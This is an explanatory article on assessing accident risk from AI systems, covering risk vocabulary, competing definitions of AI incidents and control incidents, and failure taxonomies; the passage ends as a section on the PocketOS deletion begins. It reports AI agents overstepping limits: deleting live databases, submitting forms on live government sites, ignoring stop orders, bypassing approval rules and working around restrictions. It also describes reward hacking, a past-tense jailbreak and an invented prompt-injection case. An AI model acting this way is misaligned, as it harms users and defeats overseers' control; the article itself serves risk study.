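# Accident risk from advanced AI systems: what counts as an AI accident and how it is assessed

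## What hazard, accident and risk mean, and how an AI system can do harm by accident

An AI accident is, roughly, harm that an AI system causes without its developer, operator or user intending it. Risk assessors try to work out which accidents could happen, how likely each one is and how bad it would be, to help decide whether to release, use, restrict or insure the system. Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors and aircraft this way for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

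In an invented example, a small online garden furniture shop uses an AI agent, a program that can run commands as well as write text, to tidy its software team's files. One evening a developer tells the agent to empty the test folder. Months earlier, a colleague had put a shortcut to the live customer records in that folder, and the agent's account has permission to delete those records as well as the test files. The agent follows the shortcut and deletes the records of 40,000 customers. The company restores them from the previous night's backup but loses a day's orders.

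A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm. Here the hazard is the shortcut together with the permission, and it sat in the folder for months without hurting anybody. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish hazard from risk using the example of an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small in a large liner. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, which is more of a slogan than a formula, but it shows that more safeguards can shrink a risk and never bring it to zero. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

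Suppose that a week earlier the agent had tried the same deletion and failed because another program happened to have the records locked. That would have been a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not. Near misses provide evidence about accidents without the harm, but organisations tend not to learn from them. Paté-Cornell (2025) recounts in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that there were several before the 2010 blowout of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, and that the crew hoped a well that had not yet failed would not fail on their watch. Near misses have already occurred in AI testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site instead of a practice copy. The department processed none of them.

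Severity is how bad the harm is. Money is the easiest measure, though the OECD's *Name it to tame it* also lists the number of people affected, the geographic scale and whether anyone can reverse the damage. Reversibility matters a great deal in cases like the invented one, and similar real cases have been reported. In July 2026 a developer reported that a coding agent had reset the live database of a personal project, dropping all 22 tables; according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt. The company PocketOS fared worse in April, when an agent deleted both its live database and the backups, according to the founder's account in Ticong (2026), *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes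 the loss of months of work. These are press reports and users' own accounts, so the details deserve some caution. But the initial mistake looks very similar in all three, and much of the difference in severity comes from how much the owners could recover.

Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens, and in risk management the word means the same as probability. It needs a unit, so the furniture company can't interpret "one in 12,500" without knowing that it means per clean-up run. Exposure is the amount of use over which accidents are counted, measured in runs, tasks, hours or miles for AI systems and in flight-hours for aircraft. If the company's agent does 250 runs a year, a chance of one in 12,500 per run means one deletion of live records every 50 years on average, which the owner may well not worry about. If a thousand companies use the same agent in the same way, there will be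 an average of 20 deletions a year across all of them, because the exposure is greater, even though the agent is no worse.

### Risk and the trouble with averages

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines it the same way. The obvious way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss, the average loss per year over many years. This average is useful but leaves out some information, as invented figures for the furniture company show.

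| What the agent does | Times per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year | Times per year a loss this large or larger occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes test files that a developer still needed | 2 | $500 | $1,000 | 2.02 |
| Deletes live records, and the backup works | 0.0195 | $20,000 | $390 | 0.02 |
| Deletes live records, and the backup fails | 0.0005 | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.0005 |

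The lost test files and the failed backup have the same expected loss, $1,000 a year, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. The company will probably lose test files within months, can pay for the loss out of its ordinary budget, and can try a fix and see whether the losses fall. The failed backup happens once in 2,000 years on average. Ten years of use without it are almost no evidence of safety, because even if the figure in the table is exactly right, the company has a 99.5% chance of seeing no such failure in that time. If it does happen, the $2 million loss may close the business. It is therefore sensible to act beforehand, mostly to reduce the severity, for instance by keeping a copy of the records that the agent's account cannot reach.

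Kaplan and Garrick object to "probability times consequence" for this reason, and prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. On their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario gives a triplet (s, p, x), where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage, and the risk is the set of all the triplets. The expected loss is the sum of all the products p·x. The last column of the table keeps information that is lost in this sum. Plotted against the size of the loss, that column forms a falling curve, called the risk curve, and the expected loss is only the average of that curve.

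How much weight rare, large losses deserve depends partly on who is deciding. A very large firm might reasonably treat a $2 million loss once in 2,000 years as a loss of $1,000 a year. A risk-averse decision maker gives extreme losses more weight than they get in the average, and Paté-Cornell calls expected loss insufficient for such a person. She also wants that preference kept out of the estimate. The analyst estimates how likely the failed backup is and the owner decides how much it matters, so an analyst who inflates the likelihood because the outcome is frightening is doing the owner's job.

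The table also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, which may include the agent emailing customer records to the wrong supplier. Kaplan and Garrick respond to this complaint from a critic of reactor studies by adding an "other" row for all unlisted scenarios and asking what probability it deserves in the light of experience. This at least gives people a number to debate. Because AI agents are so new, there is little experience to draw on, and the number will be uncertain.

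### What a model is, and why nobody can read its behaviour off the code

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A person writes the rules of a conventional program, but developers make nearly all current AI models through a process called training, in which nobody writes the rules. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the developer first feeds the model an immense number of examples, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, which are called weights. The developer then rewards outputs that people want and penalises outputs that they don't.

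A model does little on its own, so developers build it into a system by adding components such as a chat window, filters and web access. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. An agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one model plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives the model tools to act with. An evaluation is a systematic test of a model or system, before or after release. Deployment means putting a system to real use, either among the public or only inside the company that made it. Accidents can happen before deployment, because an agent under test may already have access to real websites and files, as the visa applications show.

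If the furniture company had cleaned up the test folder with a conventional script, anyone who knew the programming language could have checked the script for a line specifying whether to follow shortcuts, and predicted the accident. The agent has no such line to check. Whether it follows the shortcut depends on the wording of the request, whatever else it has read during the task, and billions or trillions of weights, none of which stands for "shortcuts". Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the techniques for looking inside models rest on large simplifications and can mislead. They also cite experiments in which merely putting a forbidden request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training, a weakness no one would have found by reading the code.

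Large conventional programs often surprise their developers too, but people can read the software to see what it does, and an agent accident usually involves some conventional software. The tool in the July database case, made by the company Prisma, compares versions of a database using a scratch copy, which it wipes without asking at the start of every run. This behaviour is documented. If the address of the real database is entered in the field for the scratch copy, the tool erases the real one. An assessor could have found this hazard in the manual, but could not have learned from it how often a given model will fill in the field wrongly.

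That requires running the model and observing what it does, which is why AI safety relies so heavily on evaluations. But testers cannot anticipate every use, and Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Mature safety-critical industries often have to give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that computer scientists could not yet do this for AI systems.

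Systems also differ in how a bad output leads to harm. When a chatbot gives wrong advice, a person still has to act on it and may notice the mistake, whereas an agent's output is itself the action. At the furniture company, only the permissions could have stopped the command from affecting the customer records, and they were set incorrectly.

### Who needs the assessment, and for what decision

A developer, the company that trains the model or builds the system, has to decide whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards. Unlike the furniture company, it can retrain the model. It also holds the test results, many of which it never publishes.

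A deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, here the furniture company. It makes more local decisions about which tasks to hand over, what the agent's account may access, and when a person must approve an action. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partner agencies in five countries released guidance for deployers. In the passage that TinyFish quotes, the agencies advise deployers to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This advice is for deployers who have no trustworthy estimate of how often the agent will go wrong, since they can still limit the harm when it does.

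Regulators need the assessment to decide how strict to be. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that requirements under the EU's AI Act rise with the risk, and that most applications, such as spam filters, face few rules or none. The Act also provides for withdrawal, which stops a system from reaching the market, and recall, which takes back or disables a system that customers already have. An authority needs some idea of how likely further harm is before it orders either.

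An insurer starts from the expected loss when setting a premium, and uses the rare, severe losses at the end of the risk curve to decide how much money to hold in reserve and whether to cap the cover or refuse it. AI is harder to insure in one respect, because a thousand policyholders could all claim in the same week, which seldom happens with warehouse fires. They may all run the same model, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can propagate to every application that depends on it.

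These parties will not arrive at the same number, even if they are all careful, because risk depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it wasn't risky to put his hand in, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. The developer of the tidying agent knows how often it follows shortcuts in tests, but doesn't know about the shortcut in the folder. The furniture company could find that shortcut in a minute, but doesn't know how often the agent follows one. A decent estimate needs both facts, and it is not settled who should bring them together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the things to clarify.

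### The order of the work

Established risk standards follow roughly the same steps, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as planning, identifying, analysing, evaluating and mitigating. For AI accidents, the work before deciding whether the risk is acceptable divides into slightly more steps. The assessor first defines which events count, because every later figure depends on that definition, and sorts those events by what failed. Sorting them correctly depends on knowing the cause, so someone has to investigate individual accidents properly. Someone then records the findings, including those about near misses. Because these records cover only what has already happened, the assessor adds a list of hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The assessor then estimates how likely each kind of accident is for a given amount of use and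 projects how many to expect as use grows. Finally, someone judges whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer or the deployer changes the system or its safeguards, and the assessor estimates the risk again.

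## Deciding whether an event is an AI accident

Most people would call the loss of the furniture company's customer records an accident. They would agree less about an event in which nobody was hurt, or one in which a stranger tricked the agent, and the definitions written by researchers and public bodies also differ on what counts as an accident. Assessors usually take the number of past events from someone else's list, so it helps to know which events its compilers counted.

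### What each definition requires

An early definition comes from the machine learning paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems in real use. By this definition, an event is an accident if it causes harm the designer did not intend and the design is at fault. The fault may be a wrong objective, carelessness about how the system learns, or another machine learning mistake. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster, because its designer rewarded it for cleaning without accounting for vases.

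The same paper later gives a looser version, in which a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". This drops the reference to poor design and replaces "unintended" with "unexpected". The change of word matters because a manufacturer who sells robots knowing that one in a thousand will break a vase doesn't intend the breakages but does expect them. Both versions also refer only to the designer's intentions. Read literally, the looser one would wrongly count it as an accident when a customer sends the robot next door to smash the neighbour's vase.

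The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, wrote its definitions for regulators in many countries and built them around harm. An AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
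- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is defined like an AI incident, but with "could plausibly lead to" instead of "leads to". The OECD classifies more severe events as serious AI incidents, AI disasters or serious AI hazards. Neither core definition includes intent, so a fraudster who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account causes an AI incident, as does the agent that deletes the wrong records. Near misses count as hazards, as do standing conditions such as the shortcut in the test folder.

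In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a different category, the "control incident", for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It occurs when an agent takes a significant "uninstructed" action that undermines the rules or safeguards its operator set up to limit the task or keep people in charge. Those limits can be implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The action need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the company. The threshold for "significant" is still rather open, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

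The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or some information is the target. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. They also define a control near miss as an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In most industries a near miss is an event that almost caused harm, whereas this term covers any case where an agent almost crossed a boundary, even if crossing it would have been harmless.

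### Four questions to ask in order

The definitions differ mainly in how they treat four questions: was there harm, did anyone intend it, did the AI system contribute to it, and did an attacker direct the system? An assessor who answers all four for every event can usually convert classifications from one list to another.

The first question is whether the event caused harm, because without harm it can be a hazard or a near miss but not an accident. The other questions can still usefully be asked about the harm that nearly happened. Very small harms are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an account of what the company's Claude models did against its wishes, describes its cases as having "minimal real-world impact". There was still some impact, since officials presumably had to spend some hours checking what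 had happened. An assessor needs a minimum level of harm, perhaps a sum of money or a number of working hours, and should write it down before looking at the cases.

Intent means intent to cause the harm. The furniture company's developer intended to delete files, but not the ones that were deleted. Knowing about a risk is also different from intending the result. If a company releases an agent knowing it will sometimes delete the wrong thing, it is still an accident when that happens, although whether "accident" is too kind a word is a separate dispute. If somebody did intend the harm, the event is misuse. Some cases are mixed, such as when a thief uses an agent to copy a hospital's files and accidentally crashes the hospital's computers. It seems sensible to record the crash as a consequence of misuse, because otherwise the count of accidents would vary with the number of thieves.

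To decide whether the AI system contributed, the assessor asks what would have happened without it. If a drunk driver runs into a parked self-driving car, the AI system was present but did not contribute. A contribution of any size is enough for the event to count, even if the system was not the main cause, and dividing the blame is left to an investigation. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes unauthorised access to three organisations' systems to a malfunction of the models caused by misconfigured test environments. This is an AI-generated explanation of a label in the OECD's news monitor, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. Anthropic also found biased reasoning and recklessness in the model itself.

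The question about an attacker is needed, even though attackers usually intend harm, because the usual definition of an accident only excludes harm that the developer, operator or user intended. An attacker is none of these, so every successful attack would qualify as an accident. These cases are better called misuse, because a person deliberately caused the harm. NIST, NSA and CISA instead exclude them based on who directed the action, so they also exclude an attack by a well-meaning security researcher who wants to prove a point. They also treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model, one that somebody has secretly rigged to misbehave, as instructed.

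As Hoefer notes, an attack and an agent crossing a boundary by itself can produce similar headlines, but in an attack somebody is trying to make the system misbehave. Keeping attacks separate from accidents is useful in practice because the number of attacks depends on how many attackers there are and what they stand to gain, while the number of accidents depends more on how much people use the system. Accidents can therefore reasonably be expressed as a rate per run or per hour.

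### Three cases under every definition

In an automated test at Anthropic on 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks and carried them out on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that it never reached the centre that vets such tips, and that police saw no sign of a breach of their systems. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. It also said that its own safeguards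 had limited the impact but did not make the event less serious.

The 20 visa applications came from another test, in May and August. Hoefer writes that when the practice copy of the form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's live site and submitted that instead. Fortune adds that the model should have stopped before submitting anything. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

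In the third case, which is invented, the furniture company's agent is comparing prices on suppliers' websites. An attacker has hidden a line of text on one of the pages telling any agent that reads it to email its company's customer list to a certain address, and the agent sends the details of 40,000 people. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker plants text where a model will read it and take it for an instruction.

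| Definition | False homicide tip | Visa applications | Prompt injection (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (Amodei and colleagues) | Only if a tip in the spam folder is harm | Only if unprocessed forms are harm | Doubtful: harmful and unintended by the designer, but the paper treats security as a separate problem |
| AI incident (OECD) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, through the breach of privacy |
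| AI hazard (OECD) | Yes, if police could plausibly have acted on it | Arguable | Already an incident |
| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Probably | Yes | No, an attacker directed it |
| Control near miss (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Only if it is not a control incident | No, already a control incident | No |
| Harm that developer, operator and user did not intend | No, a near miss | No, a near miss | Yes to the letter, but better called misuse |

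One of these three events is probably an incident under the OECD's definition, and the other two are control incidents. Many other events meet both definitions. The furniture company's deletion probably does, because the customer records were outside the task even though the agent's permissions covered them. The legal definitions that determine when a company must report an event differ from both.

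Under the harm-based definitions, the tip was not an accident because a spam filter stopped it. If the tip had reached detectives and they had questioned an innocent person, the same model behavior would have counted as an accident and an OECD incident. A count of harmful events therefore reflects both how models behave and how well everyone's safeguards work. That suits an insurer, who pays only when harm occurs. A developer who wants to know how often a model oversteps would do better to count control incidents, which also accumulate faster because they don't require harm.

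Control incidents have their own weakness because the operator sets the boundary. A company that gives its agents vague or generous instructions will record fewer incidents than a strict company with identical agents. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agents were "acting on their own". That description fits the visa forms, where the model was supposed to use a practice copy. It fits the Philadelphia tip less well, because that test required the model to invent a task for whatever page came up and then do it, and filling in a form is an obvious task for a page that is mostly a form. The tip probably still qualifies as a control incident, since the agencies count implicit policies and Anthropic lists sending sensitive forms on real websites "when it should not have" among the unintended behaviours, but somebody had to decide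 afterwards what the implicit policy had been.

### Harm that is neither accident nor misuse

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that using intent to divide harm from AI into misuse and accidents leaves out a third class, which they call structural risk. In this class, technology changes people's circumstances and incentives so that harm becomes more likely, even if every system works as intended and nobody misuses one. Their historical example is the railways before the First World War, which ran as planned. On one prominent but contested reading, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to start a war that few of them wanted.

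Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a country that feared losing them might strike early in a crisis. The fighting might involve no AI system, yet AI would have raised the risk of war. They don't claim to know how plausible this is.

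Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe distinguish accidents from misuse and structural risk by asking whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, while preventing an accident means making an engineer more careful or competent. Changing any one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off.

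Structure can also help cause an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash clearly counts as an accident under the four questions because a person died, nobody intended it, the AI system contributed and there was no attacker. Calling it structural as well adds information about why it happened.

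The war scenario is different because an assessor cannot attribute it to a particular system or express it as a failure rate, such as events per thousand runs. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" might still be broad enough to cover it. A total of the estimated accidents from every AI system in use would omit this kind of harm, and anyone reporting such a total should say so.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects mainly to using "accident" and "misuse" as though they covered every case. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is structural, like climate change. He rejects "misuse" as a description because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. But he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, because most people are somewhat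 selfish and will accept a little of this risk in return for a large personal benefit, and he doesn't see that as an accident either.

Krueger persuaded Steven Byrnes, one of his sharpest critics, on this narrower point. Replying under Krueger's post, Byrnes imagines a war between two countries, each with a very capable AI that does what its generals want, that kills everyone in the crossfire. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse, and agrees that these two categories are a poor way to divide up the risk of extinction. The split works much better for a deleted database or a false tip, because each involves one system and a few people, and it is fairly clear what those people wanted.

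### Whether misalignment is a kind of accident

A system is misaligned if it pursues aims or follows dispositions that its developers did not intend. The visa applications are a mild example. Fortune reports that Anthropic calls most of the behaviours it disclosed "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction when it should stop. Anthropic did not want this disposition and says it is changing its training to make it less likely. If a persistent model does serious harm, researchers will disagree about whether to call the harm an accident.

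In the same exchange under Krueger's post, Byrnes uses "accident" for every bad outcome in which an AI does things its designers never wanted, however negligent they were. He separates these from cases in which the AI does what its designers specifically intended. He uses the word partly to make clear that nobody told the AI to do harm, because he finds that newcomers who hear about AI killing people assume somebody did, and go on assuming it after many corrections.

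Rob Bensinger, another participant, goes further. If someone tries to use an AI to become a dictator and loses control of it, he classifies the resulting disaster as an accident, because the person's wishes don't affect an outcome they couldn't control. This case is less clear under the four questions, since the person intended harm, but not the harm that followed.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks as misuse, misalignment or systemic, the last of which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural. The classes depend on what is mainly responsible for the harm: people using AI as a tool, the AI system itself, or the interaction of many systems and institutions. The paper lists accidents, along with competitive pressure and corporate indifference, as "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk worse, rather than as a separate class.

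The same example can therefore be classified in different ways. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own vision. They treat this as a standard accident, caused by a badly written objective. Grey and Segerie class this sort of behaviour as misalignment. They accept such overlaps, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

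When counting past events, it is simplest to treat harm from a misaligned system as an accident and record misalignment as a cause, because no human intended the harm. There is a stronger argument for a separate class when predicting future events, because a system pursuing an aim of its own may well find the one safeguard that somebody forgot to switch on. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to build security controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. If they are right, safeguards that rarely fail by chance may fail much more often against a capable agent that keeps looking for another way to finish its task. An assessor who treated these failures as random equipment faults would then underestimate the risk.

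### Whether the word hides who is responsible

Krueger's other objection is moral. He writes that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also rejects Byrnes's broad definition of the word, writing that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe make a related objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a response to the paper by Amodei and colleagues. They argue that defining an accident as a departure from what the designer intended focuses attention on the design and away from the choices of the organisation around it and the people responsible for them. The original paper seems open to this objection. Amodei and colleagues do blame designers, but every fault they list is technical, such as a wrong objective or a careless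 learning process. None of their examples involves releasing a robot early to beat a competitor. The Uber crash would fit their scheme badly, because the fault lay in a decision to switch off a brake that might have worked.

The best reply is that in safety engineering "accident" has never meant that nobody was to blame. Rohin Shah notes under Krueger's post that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" is the term that sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Another commenter cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where the official commission had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. On this view, "accident" means only that the harm was unintended. An investigator then asks who decided what, and is freer to do so because the label does not imply an answer.

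Krueger granted that Shah had a point, but worried that blaming developers makes people think the solution is for them to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He also argued that most people take "accident" to mean something nobody could have foreseen, which has some support outside AI. One participant reported that road safety specialists are moving away from the word because it suggests that no one is at fault, and linked to a Forbes article that makes the same point. The commenter who mentioned Three Mile Island conceded that the article supports Krueger's claim, but trusted everyday experience more. A few examples on each side don't settle how most people understand the word.

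The reply seems good enough for a professional assessment, provided that the assessor goes on to examine the human decisions behind the event. The Philadelphia tip shows how easily an account can leave those decisions out. "An AI model sent a false tip to the police" is accurate, but it omits that people at Anthropic chose to run an automated test on live webpages picked at random. According to The Straits Times, the company added a validation step for such tests only after it discovered the tip.

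## Sorting accidents by what failed

Once an event counts as an accident, the assessor asks what failed, mainly to find out who could prevent the next one. The furniture company's lost records have at least four explanations: the model's behaviour, the misplaced shortcut, the agent's excessive access and the lack of any approval step. A developer who retrains the model addresses only the first.

### The schemes of 2016 and 2021

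Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. They were mostly thinking of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a formula, called the objective, scores the results. A wrong objective can cause negative side effects or reward hacking. If a robot breaks a vase while doing its job, that is a side effect. If it switches off its own vision, that is reward hacking, meaning that it scores well in a way that defeats the purpose. Adding a penalty for broken vases fixes very little, because an office has hundreds of other things the robot could damage, such as sockets and walls, and no designer will list them all.

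Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, but it is impractical to check often whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and set aside stray phones. Its owners could tell it which is which, but they would soon tire of being asked about every object. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight. A robot with the right objective can also go wrong through the way it learns. It may try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, which is the problem of safe exploration. Or it may learn to clean offices and then be put to work on a factory floor, where the same habits are dangerous. This is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it is used in.

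All five are problems for whoever builds the robot. None of them covers a caretaker who gives it the master key.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a paper for policymakers from the research centre CSET, uses three categories of failure, which it credits to the safety team at the AI company DeepMind. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Side effects and reward hacking are specification failures, and distributional shift falls under robustness. Assurance is broader than scalable oversight because it includes monitoring by operators after a system's release.

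Most of Arnold and Toner's scenarios are invented, but one pair shows why it is useful to sort accidents by cause. A power company's software shuts down several plants after an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The company adds a filter for bad data. During a heat wave a year later, the new version runs the turbines until they break, because its objective includes profit but not wear. Customers lose power both times, but the first accident is a robustness failure and the second is a specification failure, so the filter did not prevent the second blackout.

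### Six categories and a case for each

Together with later collections of cases, these schemes give about six categories worth separating.

A system with a wrongly specified objective does harm while working as built. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which draws on more than 200 real incidents, describes an audit of Amazon's search engine. The engine is meant to promote popular and relevant products, but for common vaccine searches it ranked products containing misinformation above accurate ones. This looks like a side effect in the 2016 sense, since the ranking took account of popularity but apparently not accuracy. Arnold and Toner's examples of reward hacking come from the laboratory. In one, a boat in a video game learned to earn points by setting itself on fire. They hoped that testing would catch most failures of this kind before release.

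A model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, because training fits it to the examples it has seen and guarantees little about others. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives a user's account of an agent that processed customer refunds through a payment service. When something changed upstream, the agent treated the change as a passing glitch and began editing the refund records directly. The user found out in a routine audit that the records showed refunds no customer had received. The paper classes the case as a failure to adapt to the environment.

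Failures of monitoring and assurance let an error continue after somebody should have caught it. Hoffmann's clearest case is an algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

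Excessive permissions and poor setup are failures on the operator's side. They include the misconfigured test environments behind some of the 2026 testing incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, so it bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a service of Amazon's cloud business offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours.

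Over-reliance means that a person who should check the system accepts what it produces. Hoffmann describes a company that ran English tests for immigrants to the United Kingdom and used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the test. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have made anybody suspicious of it, but staff still invalidated more than half of the flagged results. The government cancelled thousands of visas. The term "over-reliance" can put too much of the blame on the person, though. US road safety investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system returned control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do much.

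AI systems can also cause harm together even when each works properly on its own. Suppose two furniture shops each tell a pricing agent to undercut the other by 1%. Neither agent malfunctions, but by morning both shops are selling benches below cost. A related mechanism is the cascading failure, which *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fault that spreads beyond its origin across agents, workflows or a whole fleet. Well-documented accidents of this kind are hard to find. Wang and colleagues mention a taxonomy of failures among cooperating agents, but it is based on recordings of agents at work, not reports of harm. The category is probably still worth keeping, since companies now run agents in large teams.

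### What agents have added

Wang and colleagues sort incidents by what the user could have done about them, whereas older schemes mostly sort them by what went wrong in the system. They derived 12 failure modes from 695 reported incidents in two public databases, so their list contains only failures that somebody reported, unlike lists drawn up to search for future hazards. An incident can have several modes. The most common, found in 261 incidents, is the boundary violation, in which an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. These counts reflect what the press reports rather than how often agents fail.

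Their most useful addition is to separate four problems that can follow the first mistake. First, the user may not notice the error, as when a coding agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault reached more than 170 apps. Second, the user may notice but have no time to stop the action. Third, the user may have time, but the stop command doesn't work. In one case, an agent kept deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated orders to stop. Fourth, the user may be unable to undo the damage. Arnold and Toner would class all four as assurance failures, but they need different remedies. For example, a delay before deletion gives the user time to stop it, but only helps if the user notices the error.

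All 12 modes appear both when a person takes part in each step and when the agent works alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. Their evidence supports this reasonably well as a description, but they compared different products in different situations and never tested the same agent under two configurations.

The categories also show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of agent failures and weaknesses. Of these, 92 are safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of those 92 did real harm. They then examined InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents. All of the tests involve an attacker, so a developer whose agent passed them all would learn nothing about accidents like the furniture company's.

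### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The day after the accident, its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to his account, Cursor supplied the coding tool, Anthropic supplied the model inside it (Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway hosted the database.

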